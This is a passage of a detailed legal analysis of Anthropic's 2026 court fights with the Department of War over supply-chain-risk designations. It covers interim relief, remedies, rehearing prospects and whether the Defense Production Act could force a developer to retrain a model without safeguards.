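Anthropic's revenue estimates covered much more than its own contracts with the Department. The company had projected several hundred million dollars in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026, and billions within five years. Within days of the February 27 posts, three deals worth more than $180 million fell through just before closing, and over a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave the wide range for lost 2026 revenue because the loss depended on how broadly customers interpreted the government's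 measures.

Much of that range was irrelevant to the April panel's decision because the panel was considering only the Section 4713 designation. By April 8, Lin's injunction had already suspended the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings. *Winter* supports counting only the harm that remains. Roberts and Breyer both faulted the lower courts for not asking how much harm the sonar would still do once the Navy had accepted the other four conditions. The panel did not mention Lin's ruling, although the D.C. Circuit docket records a letter from Anthropic about additional authorities late on March 26, the day she issued it. Still, by *Winter*'s reasoning, Anthropic's success in California weakened its claim to further relief in Washington.

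The courts also disagreed about what interim relief would require the Department to do. The government told Lin that an injunction would expose national security systems to sabotage by a hostile supplier. She answered that her order did not require the Department to keep Claude on those systems. The government also asked for a bond, money that a plaintiff deposits to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves mistaken. Lin set it at $100, partly because the government had presented no evidence that it would lose anything.

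The government did not seek an emergency stay of Lin's injunction, which suggests that it could tolerate the order. On April 22 it asked her to pause the whole lawsuit, which would have left the injunction in force, and Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) reports that she refused. The government may have felt little urgency because the Section 4713 designation was still in place, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) noted.

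The panel overstated the effect of a stay when it said in April that one would "force" the military to prolong its dealings with Anthropic. Suspending the designation would not have required anyone to buy Claude, and the Department could still have ended its own contracts under ordinary procurement rules. The panel's concern makes more sense for other contractors. Without the designation, a contractor might have kept Claude in a system the Army relied on, and the Department would have needed another way to remove it. But the panel did not discuss a partial stay, such as one that kept Claude out of weapons and intelligence systems and suspended the rest of the exclusion.

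An applicant for a stay generally has to satisfy every part of the test, so the panel could stop once it found that Anthropic had failed one. The Supreme Court did the same in *Winter*. But weighing the hardships without estimating who will win makes sense only if one side's hardship is far greater than the other's. Under Posner's formula, if the harm to the military were a hundred times the harm to Anthropic, even a 95 percent chance of winning would not justify a stay. If it were only three times as large, any chance above 75 percent would. The panel seems to have thought the difference was enormous, since it compared a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with wartime military technology.

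Although the panel expedited the case, the court did not rule until September 25 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), 170 days after the panel refused the stay. The Department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed at the beginning of September, so even a victory for Anthropic would have come after it. The plaintiffs in *Winter* agreed at oral argument that the preliminary injunction was "the whole ball game". For a supplier facing a removal deadline, the decision on a stay may matter almost as much.

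### When a loss of speech rights is irreparable

*Elrod v. Burns* (1976) concerned a new Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, who had fired or threatened to fire Republican employees. Three justices wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms, even briefly, "unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury". Courts have repeated that sentence since, and Lin applied the Ninth Circuit's version. She reasoned that the retaliatory measures caused Anthropic a constitutional injury for as long as they remained in force, whether or not they had silenced the company.

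The April panel wanted evidence that Anthropic had spoken less during the lawsuit. It found none, and concluded that the remaining effects of any retaliation were financial. This reasoning has some logic because interim relief is supposed to prevent future harm, and if a company keeps criticizing the government despite losing contracts, a stay will mainly protect the contracts.

But the panel's approach favors developers that are easily intimidated. If the Department punished two developers for the same newspaper article, and one stopped giving interviews while the other continued, only the one that stopped would have a speech injury that justified a stay.

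Retaliation's effect on other people is a better reason to treat it as urgent. Lin cited the AI workers' warnings about professional debate and small developers' uncertainty about whether they could still use Claude to write code. Anthropic does not suffer those harms, so they belong under the public interest factor. Employees of OpenAI and Google had also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, but the panel did not discuss whether the exclusion would silence anyone else.

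The two courts similarly disagreed about the missing hearing. The panel thought a hearing mattered to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts, while Lin also counted the damage to the company's reputation. She had the better argument on this point, because someone whom the government publicly calls a security risk has an interest in answering the charge even if no contract depends on it.

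### Lost revenue and good publicity

Financial loss is not usually irreparable harm, because the losing party can pay damages later. But the federal government is generally immune from damages claims unless Congress has allowed them. Neither court saw a way for Anthropic to recover its lost sales, so both treated the losses as irreparable. Almost any excluded supplier could show the same, so the main dispute is over how large the loss is and what the court weighs against it.

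The panel quoted a public statement by Dario Amodei as evidence that the harm was limited. On March 5, he had reassured customers that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Such reassurances can undermine a developer's request for emergency relief, but a dramatic account of its losses in court may frighten the same customers away.

The panel also noted that Anthropic might have gained from the dispute. Amodei had told employees that Claude was second in the App Store, and a trade publication suggested that the $200 million the company gave up might be excellent marketing. These gains are relevant to whether the company will survive until judgment, but less relevant to the harm the exclusion caused, because Anthropic might have attracted many of the same consumers if the Department had only ended its contract. New app subscriptions also do not help a company return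 to a weapons program whose designers have switched to a competitor.

### Whether the public interest can favor an unlawful act

Lin quoted a Ninth Circuit precedent that the government "cannot suffer harm from an injunction that merely ends an unlawful practice." If that were always true, a developer with a winning case would almost automatically win on the balance of hardships too.

*Winter* is hard to reconcile with such a broad rule, because Roberts would have ruled for the Navy even if it had broken the law. He relied on *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), in which the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea off Vieques, Puerto Rico, during training exercises without a water pollution permit. The trial judge ordered the Navy to apply for one but let the exercises continue in the meantime, and the Supreme Court held that judges have discretion to do this.

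In both cases, however, the Navy's violation was missing paperwork, while the disputed order would have restricted its training. A judge could make the Navy write its impact statement or apply for its permit without interrupting the training. If an exclusion is itself the illegal act, a court cannot stop the violation without lifting the exclusion.

Lin's rule is therefore most convincing for a measure that officials had no power to adopt, such as Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. It is weaker for an exclusion whose only fault is that the Secretary skipped a hearing. If the Secretary could lawfully impose the same exclusion a month later, the public may be better off if it stays in place while he hears the supplier's side.

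The disagreement also shows up in Posner's formula, which discounts the government's harm by the chance that the government is acting illegally. In the earlier example, a developer with an 80 percent chance of winning would get its injunction because its harm counts for $160 million and the government's $400 million counts for only $80 million. Roberts counted the Navy's harm in full. Under his approach, the same developer would lose because the government's harm would count for the full $400 million.

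### How much weight wartime carries

The April panel mentioned the ongoing military conflict both when it described the government's interests and when it balanced the equities. Courts have the strongest reasons to defer during such a conflict. But *Winter* concerned training exercises, so courts can also defer to military judgments when there is no war.

The evidence in *Winter* was also unusually specific. Named officers described how each condition would disrupt a particular kind of exercise, and Roberts deferred to their "specific, predictive judgments". The April panel relied on more general points, including Hegseth's January memorandum, the Department's need for updates from Anthropic, Claude's built-in safeguards and the earlier disagreement about military use. The panel did not identify an operation that would be harmed if contractors kept using Claude for a few more months.

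Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in both courts. In California, Lin quoted military leaders' warning that the government's measures would "materially detract from military readiness and operational safety". A judge who follows *Winter* will probably give more weight to serving officers, who know the current threats and answer for the results. Still, the retired officers' brief offers courts an alternative to the government's account of what military readiness requires.

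The panel also considered the broken relationship between the two sides, citing a leaked message in which Amodei called some of the Department's statements "just straight up lies". The message came too late to explain the designation, but a court weighing hardships looks forward, so later evidence can count. However, a company that angrily denounced an illegal punishment would then be helping to keep it in force. It would be fairer to ask whether the hostility had affected the work, for instance because Anthropic's engineers had stopped fixing faults.

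### One developer, four changes

In a hypothetical case, a developer's model sorts intelligence reports for the Army and several of its contractors. During a war, the developer refuses a contract clause and explains why in a newspaper. The Secretary calls its executives traitors and, citing Section 3252, bars it from all defense contracts and subcontracts. The developer expects to lose $200 million this year. Nobody has shown that it can access a model it has already delivered. The developer asks a federal court in California for a preliminary injunction.

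The developer would probably get a preliminary injunction, as Anthropic did. It has good evidence of retaliation and no way to recover the money it loses, and the court can grant the injunction while leaving the Army free to stop using the model. The developer's weakest factor is the balance of hardships, because of the war.

If the Secretary had made no hostile statements, the developer's likelihood of success on the merits would weaken more than any other factor. The developer could still argue that an open refusal is not sabotage by an adversary, but it would lose most of its evidence of the Secretary's motive. Its case for irreparable harm would also weaken, because it could no longer point to a probable free speech violation and a quiet exclusion would do less damage to its reputation. If the judge found only "serious questions" on the merits, the balance of hardships would have to tip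 sharply in the developer's favor, which is difficult to show in wartime.

If the insults were restored but the exclusion covered only systems that select targets, the expected loss might fall to $15 million. An injunction would affect only the Army's most sensitive work, so the hardships would shift toward the government. The merits would too, because a narrow exclusion fits the stated danger better and looks less like punishment. A court in the Ninth Circuit would still treat the speech injury as irreparable, however little money was involved. But the developer could easily lose on the balance of hardships, which gives a careful official a strong reason to draw an exclusion narrowly.

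Proof of remote control would hurt the developer's case most. Suppose the exclusion is broad again, but Army engineers have found a maintenance connection through which the developer can switch the model off. A mistaken injunction could now cost lives, so the balance of hardships would shift sharply toward the government. The developer's case on the merits would also weaken, because the government can argue that it would have excluded any supplier with such a switch. A judge might suspend the exclusion for contractors' unrelated office work but would be very unlikely to suspend it for military systems. If the engineers could close the connection in an afternoon, however, much of the government's hardship would disappear, and the developer could argue that the Secretary had an obvious alternative to exclusion.

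The final variation keeps the original facts but removes the war. The developer loses the same revenue and has the same evidence of the government's motive. The balance of hardships shifts in its favor because a few months' delay is less dangerous in peacetime, and the government has a weaker excuse for acting without notice. In California, an injunction was already likely and becomes more so. In the D.C. Circuit, peace might have changed the result in April, since the panel decided the motion on the balance of hardships alone. Anthropic's case would still not have been easy, because the Supreme Court sided with the Navy in *Winter* even though the sailors were only training.

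## What a winning developer obtains and what appeals may change

An AI developer that wins against the government can compete for government business again, but the win does not restore the business it lost. Judge Lin's August judgment canceled or blocked nearly every measure she had the power to review. About six weeks later, the Department of War confirmed that it had stopped using Claude.

### Declaration, vacatur and injunction

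A declaration is a court's formal statement that the government acted illegally. It does not order anyone to do anything, though officials usually respect it. Vacatur cancels an agency's action, so officials can no longer rely on it. An injunction orders officials to do something or to stop, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt.

Suppose a court rules that the Secretary excluded a developer because of a newspaper article. With a declaratory judgment, the developer could show nervous customers that the exclusion was illegal. Vacatur would remove the exclusion, but the Secretary could immediately sign another one. An injunction could forbid the Secretary from reviving the same measure.

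Anthropic asked for all three remedies and got them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Lin declared that the government's measures violated the First Amendment, due process and the Administrative Procedure Act. She vacated the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and other agencies' steps to carry out the President's directive. She also enjoined the government from enforcing its directives. She sent the designation back to the Department, which can issue a new one if it finds a lawful basis.

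The government objected to each remedy and argued that a court cannot issue a declaration against the President. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that Trump was not a defendant and that its orders applied to the agencies carrying out his directive. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court similarly stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills through a case against the Commerce Secretary.

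The government also wanted Lin to return the designation to the Department without canceling it. Courts sometimes do this when an agency's mistakes are minor or when cancellation would cause serious disruption. The Ninth Circuit once left a flawed environmental decision in place because canceling it might have led to blackouts. Lin found the errors serious. She saw no comparable danger because her March injunction had suspended the designation for five months and the government had identified no resulting harm.

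Finally, the government argued that Anthropic could not have both vacatur and an injunction. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court said a judge should not add an injunction if vacatur is enough. Lin thought it was not enough, because vacatur would leave the President's directive in place and agencies could start following it again. Anthropic had also offered evidence, which the government did not rebut, that without an order its revenue from defense contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen and that agencies had not yet terminated its contracts. Lin attributed both facts to the March injunction.

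### The claims Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that the President had violated the separation of powers because neither a statute nor the Constitution let him order every agency to stop using one company's products. Lin rejected this claim. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), alleging that the President exceeded a statute is not enough to raise a constitutional claim. Anthropic had cited four procurement laws only in passing. It also had not shown that the directive clearly exceeded the President's own constitutional authority.

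Some scholars think courts now read *Dalton* too broadly. An article in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that the decision did not rule out constitutional claims against a President who acts without statutory authority. It criticizes three D.C. Circuit panels for treating *Dalton* as if it did.

This loss did Anthropic little harm because its speech and due process claims covered the same directive. It would matter more to a developer that had said nothing in public. If a President quietly told all agencies to stop buying that developer's models, the developer would have almost no evidence of retaliation and would need to base its case on a procurement statute that the order violated.

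Lin's rulings also differed by agency. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority, and she ruled for Anthropic on that claim against the Department of War and, as MeriTalk noted, eight other agencies, including the Treasury. Five others, among them NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, defeated that claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision, but they lost on free speech and due process. Agencies that had taken no relevant action won on every claim.

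### No court has ordered the government to buy a model

The August judgment, like the March injunction, lets agencies end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Department can reject a supplier's terms but cannot use powers outside the transaction to punish the supplier for refusing.

Anthropic never asked a court to make the Department keep Claude. A judge would be reluctant to order that anyway, because someone would then have to supervise how the military used a product it did not want. Even a company that proves an agency ran an unfair contract competition usually gets a new competition rather than the contract.

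The Department kept moving its work to other suppliers while the lawsuits continued. On September 11, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to finish moving the classified work within weeks. The Department's chief technology officer said about 90 percent of it had already moved (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In October, officials told the BBC that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

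In early October, seven months after Hegseth found the risk urgent enough to skip advance notice, the military was still using Claude, including for operations against Iran, according to the BBC's sources. This continued use suggests that commanders did not expect Claude to fail them mid-operation. But a former defense official also told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful, which supports the government's worry about depending on a supplier it disagrees with.

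The Section 4713 designation still stands, which further limits the value of the California judgment. By early December 2026, the two courts' rulings had left potential customers in different positions.

| Who wants to use Claude | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The Department of War | Excluded under Section 4713, and the Department has moved to other suppliers |
| A defense contractor, in its work for the Department | Excluded under Section 4713 |
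| The same contractor, in work for other customers | Free to use it, because Lin vacated Hegseth's ban |
| The Treasury or another civilian agency | Free to use it or not, because Lin blocked the President's directive |

The judgment therefore helps a developer most in the civilian market. A developer that sold only to the military would gain almost nothing from winning under Section 3252 if it lost under Section 4713.

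Even a reversal in the D.C. Circuit would not restore Anthropic's direct sales to the Department. Hegseth's January memorandum requires an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and no court has blocked that policy. Unless the Department changed the policy or Anthropic accepted the clause, a reversal would help the company mainly by removing the security label and letting other contractors use Claude in defense products.

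### Orders that protect only the winner

A court order for one developer usually does little for other developers. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), states, immigrant groups and expectant parents challenged President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, and trial judges blocked it nationwide. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that judges probably have no power to issue such "universal" injunctions. An injunction can go only as far as necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

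That relief can still help other people. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the example of someone who sues a neighbor for playing loud music. If the judge orders the neighbor to turn it off, everyone nearby gets some quiet. Similarly, Lin's order helps a company that sells boots to the Army and uses Claude for its payroll. Anthropic would not have complete relief if its customers risked their military contracts by dealing with it.

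A rival developer with the same two usage restrictions gets no such protection. If the Department designated that developer under Section 3252, the developer would have to file its own lawsuit. It could cite Lin's reasoning, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges. Several developers could sue together or ask a judge to certify a class, which *CASA* still allows.

The government's victory has a wider effect than Lin's judgment, which directly protects only one developer. The D.C. Circuit's September decision binds later panels of that court, and because Congress sends every Section 4713 challenge there, the decision governs developers across the country.

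*CASA* did not decide whether vacatur under the Administrative Procedure Act can benefit people who did not sue. This hardly matters for a designation, which names one company. It would matter if a developer challenged Hegseth's January memorandum and a court agreed to review it. Vacatur could remove the "any lawful use" requirement for every supplier, while an injunction might remove it only for the developer that sued.

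### Claims for money under a contract

A developer may also want the money it expected to earn. Under the Tucker Act, most contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages for a broken contract, but it generally cannot order an agency to keep performing it.

Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 made this rule more important. In *Department of Education v. California*, states sued over teacher-training grants that the government had terminated, and a trial judge ordered the payments to continue. The Supreme Court suspended that order by a vote of five to four, saying that the Administrative Procedure Act probably does not let a trial court enforce a contractual obligation to pay money.

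In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court split a similar case in two. The government had ended medical research grants after adopting new guidance on which subjects to fund. Four justices would have sent the whole dispute to the Court of Federal Claims, and four would have kept all of it in the trial court. Justice Barrett's vote decided both halves. The researchers had to take their claims over the grants to the Court of Federal Claims, but the trial court could review the guidance.

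Lin's judgment is fairly safe under these orders because Anthropic based its claims on the Constitution and federal statutes and did not ask her to order the Department to pay anything. A developer that combined such claims with a demand for payment would have more trouble. If the Department excluded a developer under Section 4713 and ended its $30 million contract with $4 million of completed work unpaid, the developer would challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit and ask the Court of Federal Claims for the $4 million. It probably would not recover its lost profits on the other $26 million, because federal contracts usually let the government end them for its own convenience and pay only for completed work and certain costs. Anthropic's agreement was worth "up to" $200 million, which is a ceiling, not a commitment to spend that much.

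The government has an incentive to describe a whole dispute as contractual. The September majority called this dispute contractual at its core, and government lawyers could quote that remark in a case where the Department had only ended an agreement. They could not use it to move a Section 4713 challenge to another court, because Congress assigned those challenges to the D.C. Circuit.

### The October rehearing petition

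To get a rehearing en banc, a party normally has to show that the panel's decision conflicts with precedent or raises a question of exceptional importance. Anthropic argues both in its October 13 petition, and Bot Mutiny summarizes the petition's four main points.

Anthropic argues that the majority's reading of the statute lets the Secretary exclude any contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". This argument is probably the best reason for the full court to take the case, because the reading applies to every technology supplier and no other appeals court can correct it.

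Anthropic contends on procedural grounds that Hegseth claimed urgency in "a single conclusory sentence" and that the majority should not have excused the missing notice as harmless. It also says the decision gives an American company "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The comparison is effective, but Anthropic could win on these arguments and still be excluded, because the court usually leaves a designation in force when it finds only a procedural error.

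Anthropic's free speech argument relies on Hegseth's phrases, including "defective altruism" and "ideology". The panel had already interpreted such insults as anger about the refused contract term, so Michael's written complaints about the press remain the company's stronger evidence.

Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to grant the petition, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Bot Mutiny had seen no government response by the day after the filing, and a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the litigation. The government's early silence means little, because federal appeals rules forbid a response unless the court asks for one. A court ordinarily asks before it grants rehearing, so a request would be an encouraging sign for Anthropic, though it wouldn't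 guarantee rehearing.

### Will the full court take the case?

Morse predicted a rehearing on the basis of three earlier reversals. The court's history supports that prediction, although the best-known reversals differ from Anthropic's case in important ways.

In 2020 the full court reversed two panels that had sided with the Trump administration. One panel had ordered a trial judge to dismiss the prosecution of Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser, as the Justice Department wanted. The other had blocked a House committee from suing to enforce a subpoena against Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. Both cases concerned the executive's relations with another branch and did not require the judges to second-guess a military official's assessment of a risk.

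The full D.C. Circuit acted quickly again in April 2025, when it restored two members of independent boards whom Trump had fired, in *Harris v. Bessent* (2025). The vote was 7–4, Fox News reported. But the Supreme Court let the firings take effect again the next month, and in December a D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the President in *Gwynne A. Wilcox v. Donald J. Trump* (2025). Judges who expect the Supreme Court to disagree with them may hesitate to rehear a case about military procurement.

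*Al-Hela v. Biden* (2023) is a closer comparison because it involved national security and fair procedure. A panel had held that the Due Process Clause does not protect foreign detainees at Guantanamo Bay. The full court set that holding aside, assumed for the sake of argument that the clause applied, and still rejected the detainee's objections to the government's use of secret evidence. Anthropic could get a similar result if the full court narrowed the definition of supply chain risk but found that Claude still met it.

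The D.C. Circuit may well have the votes for a rehearing. A petition needs a majority of the eligible active judges, which means six if all eleven take part. The seven judges who restored the board members in 2025 could grant it by themselves. Judge Henderson voted the other way in that case and also sided with the executive on the Flynn and McGahn panels, so her dissent in September makes it harder to see Anthropic's case as a simple division between liberal and conservative judges. The court also remains willing to reconsider rulings for this administration. In June 2026, a majority voted to rehear *In re Trump*, which arose from the 2025 deportation flights to El Salvador.

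Still, full-court rehearings are rare, and judges often vote against one even when they doubt the panel was right. In 2025 the court declined to rehear a dispute over the Associated Press's access to the White House. According to an opinion quoted in Reason, one judge had "some reservations" about the panel's decision but thought the case did not meet the standard for rehearing, partly because the decision was a temporary stay that set no precedent. Lawfare reported that the court also denied part of a rehearing request in a Voice of America case that May. The September decision is different because it settles the merits and binds future panels.

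The panel also avoided a direct conflict with Lin by stressing that the two statutes have different definitions. The full court may see less urgency now that the Department has replaced Claude.

A rehearing seems somewhat more likely than not. Anthropic's chance of getting the exclusion lifted is lower, because it could win a rehearing and then lose, or win only on procedure. The D.C. Circuit normally cancels the panel's judgment when it agrees to rehear a case, but Hegseth's determination and the exclusion would stay in force until the full court ruled or granted a stay.

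### What the Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court could settle

The Ninth Circuit can review only the measures that were before Lin. If the government missed the October 26 deadline for appealing the August judgment, Anthropic's victory is final and the Ninth Circuit will probably never decide whether Lin was right.

If the government appealed, the Ninth Circuit could decide whether an open refusal can ever be a supply chain risk under Section 3252. It could also decide whether officials' social media posts count as agency action that a court can set aside, and whether the evidence of retaliation was clear enough to rule without a trial. A decision for Anthropic would bind federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where many AI developers are based. It would not affect the Section 4713 designation.

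The Supreme Court could review both cases. Anthropic would have 90 days after the D.C. Circuit denied rehearing to ask the Court to hear the Section 4713 case, and four justices would have to agree to hear it. The Court often takes cases to resolve disagreements among appeals courts, but no such disagreement can develop over Section 4713. Anthropic would have to argue that this makes review more important, since a mistake would otherwise stand until Congress or the D.C. Circuit corrected it.

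The justices could settle what "manipulate" means and whether a prompt hearing afterward is enough when officials claim urgency. They would be less likely to decide why Hegseth acted, because the Court seldom reexamines facts. It could instead clarify when the government must prove that it would have excluded a company regardless of the company's speech, and then send the case back. Anthropic could lose on the meaning of Section 4713 and still keep its California judgment, which rests on a narrower statutory definition and on the Constitution.

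## When the government compels a developer to supply or change a model

A buyer that dislikes a developer's terms can go elsewhere, and even Judge Lin left the Department of War free to do that. But when the government orders a developer to deliver or change a model, it is acting as a sovereign rather than a customer. It therefore needs a law that allows the order, and it loses the extra leeway courts give it to manage its own contracts. A compelled developer gets paid but loses control of its model, which it would have kept if the government had excluded it and it had lost sales instead.

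Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both compulsion and designation on February 24. By February 27, the administration had apparently dropped compulsion in favor of designation, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). As a result, no court has decided whether the government can order an AI developer to remove safeguards.

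### What the Defense Production Act covers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct private industry toward military needs. Hegseth was probably relying on Title I when he made his threat, according to a legal analysis published the next day, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President require that performance under contracts he considers necessary for national defense "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". A developer short of computing capacity would have to run the Army's requests before a bank's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and it plainly covers faster access to an existing model.

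The President can also require a company to accept a defense contract if he finds it capable of performing one. A separate clause lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" under "such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used this clause to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents have barely used it since.

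It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to supply a product it does not already make, such as a model trained without safeguards. Agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency think it does. A developer that can train a model with safeguards can presumably train one without them, and the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. Courts have also read the government's powers broadly. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Fifth Circuit held that the Act covered even informal pressure to put military work first during the Vietnam War, which excused a manufacturer's late delivery of airliners. But that dispute was over whose planes came first, so the court did not decide whether the government could require a manufacturer to build a different kind of plane.

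The narrower reading relies on the same text, which lets the President require a company to accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority". That phrase suggests Congress was concerned with the order in which companies fill contracts. Baker argues that if Congress wanted companies to accept contracts for unfamiliar products, that "ought to be clearly stated in the law". Under a Commerce Department regulation, a company may reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling also helps a developer. As Endrias and Rozenshtein note, Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three justices on this point, saw no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency laws. The government can reply that the statute in that case never mentioned tariffs, whereas the Defense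 Production Act is explicitly about compulsion.

### The same model on new terms, or a new model

If the Department of War ordered the Claude Gov model it already has, but without the two usage restrictions, the government would argue that this is the same product with a different contract. Anthropic would answer that it doesn't sell Claude without those restrictions to anyone. It could add that the Commerce regulation lets a company reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", although the Commerce Department can override that too. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers not to expect a "slam dunk" for either side. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favored the government.

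Evidence from the California case has since strengthened the government's argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions are purely contractual, so deleting them would change the contract but not the model. That finding helped Anthropic against the sabotage theory but would hurt it in a dispute over compulsion.

An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) explains that removing safety training produces a different system whose behavior is hard to predict. The government could not easily disagree, because it successfully defended the Section 4713 designation on the theory that Anthropic's training controls what Claude will do, which implies that different training makes a different product. The government's best answer is that Anthropic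 already adapts models for national security customers, so further adaptation is a service it already performs. That argument might work for an order to stop Claude from refusing some category of intelligence report, but it is much less convincing for an order to train Claude to select and strike targets by itself.

Title I also excludes "contracts of employment", so the Department could order a company to retrain its model but not order its engineers to stay and do the work. A developer whose training team resigned might be unable to comply. The Act's criminal penalties, up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, apply only to willful violations.

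The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two findings the President must make before using Title I. The material must be scarce and essential to national defense, and the military must be unable to get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Defense Production Act itself requires these findings for controlling a material's general distribution to civilians, so an order to a single developer might not need them. If it did, Hegseth's remark that the Department had many other vendors would make the findings harder to support.

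Bullock expected a developer that received an order to comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. Many companies would give in before that. Baker pointed out that the government can often get what it wants just because it might have the power.

The power is also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of a stopgap spending law, moved the Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The President signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Congress let the Act lapse for several weeks in late 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts but can arguably still place priority orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated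 Contracts and Orders*.

### The steel seizure

If the Act does not cover an order, the President might claim the power to issue it anyway. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when a steelworkers' strike was about to begin and American troops in Korea needed weapons made of steel. He ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman relied on his constitutional powers instead of a particular statute.

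The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the steel companies in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. The majority did not dispute that a stoppage would be dangerous. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the President needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to settle labor disputes. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that Truman had not met their conditions. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought a President with troops in combat could keep the mills open until Congress acted, especially since Truman had promised to follow whatever Congress decided.

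Black had already accepted that Congress could draft industry for war. In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1942), a dispute over shipbuilders' profits from the First World War, he wrote that Congress's power to draft businesses "can be no less" than its power to draft soldiers. His objection in 1952 was that Congress had not used that power.

Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Jackson's, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done.

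| What Congress has done | The President's power | An AI order that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the act | At its greatest | Priority access to an existing model under Title I |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | Retraining, if a court decides that Title I does not cover new products but does not rule them out |
| Forbidden it, openly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | Retraining, if Congress has passed a law protecting a supplier's safeguards |

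The government would argue that Title I of the Defense Production Act authorizes a retraining order. A developer would argue that Congress set the limits of compulsion in Title I, and that an order exceeding them defies Congress. *Youngstown* gives the developer some support, because the majority counted Truman's failure to use the available statutes against him. But Title I is worded broadly enough that a judge might put the order in the middle category of Jackson's concurrence, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson expected the result in such cases to depend more on events than on abstract theory.

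The government might also take a copy of Claude's weights and retrain the model. That would avoid forcing Anthropic's staff to do the work, but it would look more like Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. The military draft law still lets a President seize a company's plant if the company refuses a compulsory order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. A court would have to stretch those words to cover model weights. The Constitution would also require the government to pay for what it took.

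### Apple and the locked iPhone

Rozenshtein considers the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple the closest analogy to forced retraining, because the government wanted Apple to write software that would make its own product less safe.

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had one attacker's locked work phone, and Apple had no software that could open it. On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help by writing a version of the phone's operating system without the features that slowed passcode guesses and could erase the phone after ten wrong ones. Pym issued the order before hearing from Apple. She used the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers.

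Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It asked Pym to cancel the order, arguing that Congress had never given courts such a power and that the government could not force a company to write code it considered dangerous.

On February 29 James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in New York, refused a similar but less demanding request in a drug case. The phone ran older software, so Apple could extract the data without writing anything new. Orenstein concluded that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer".

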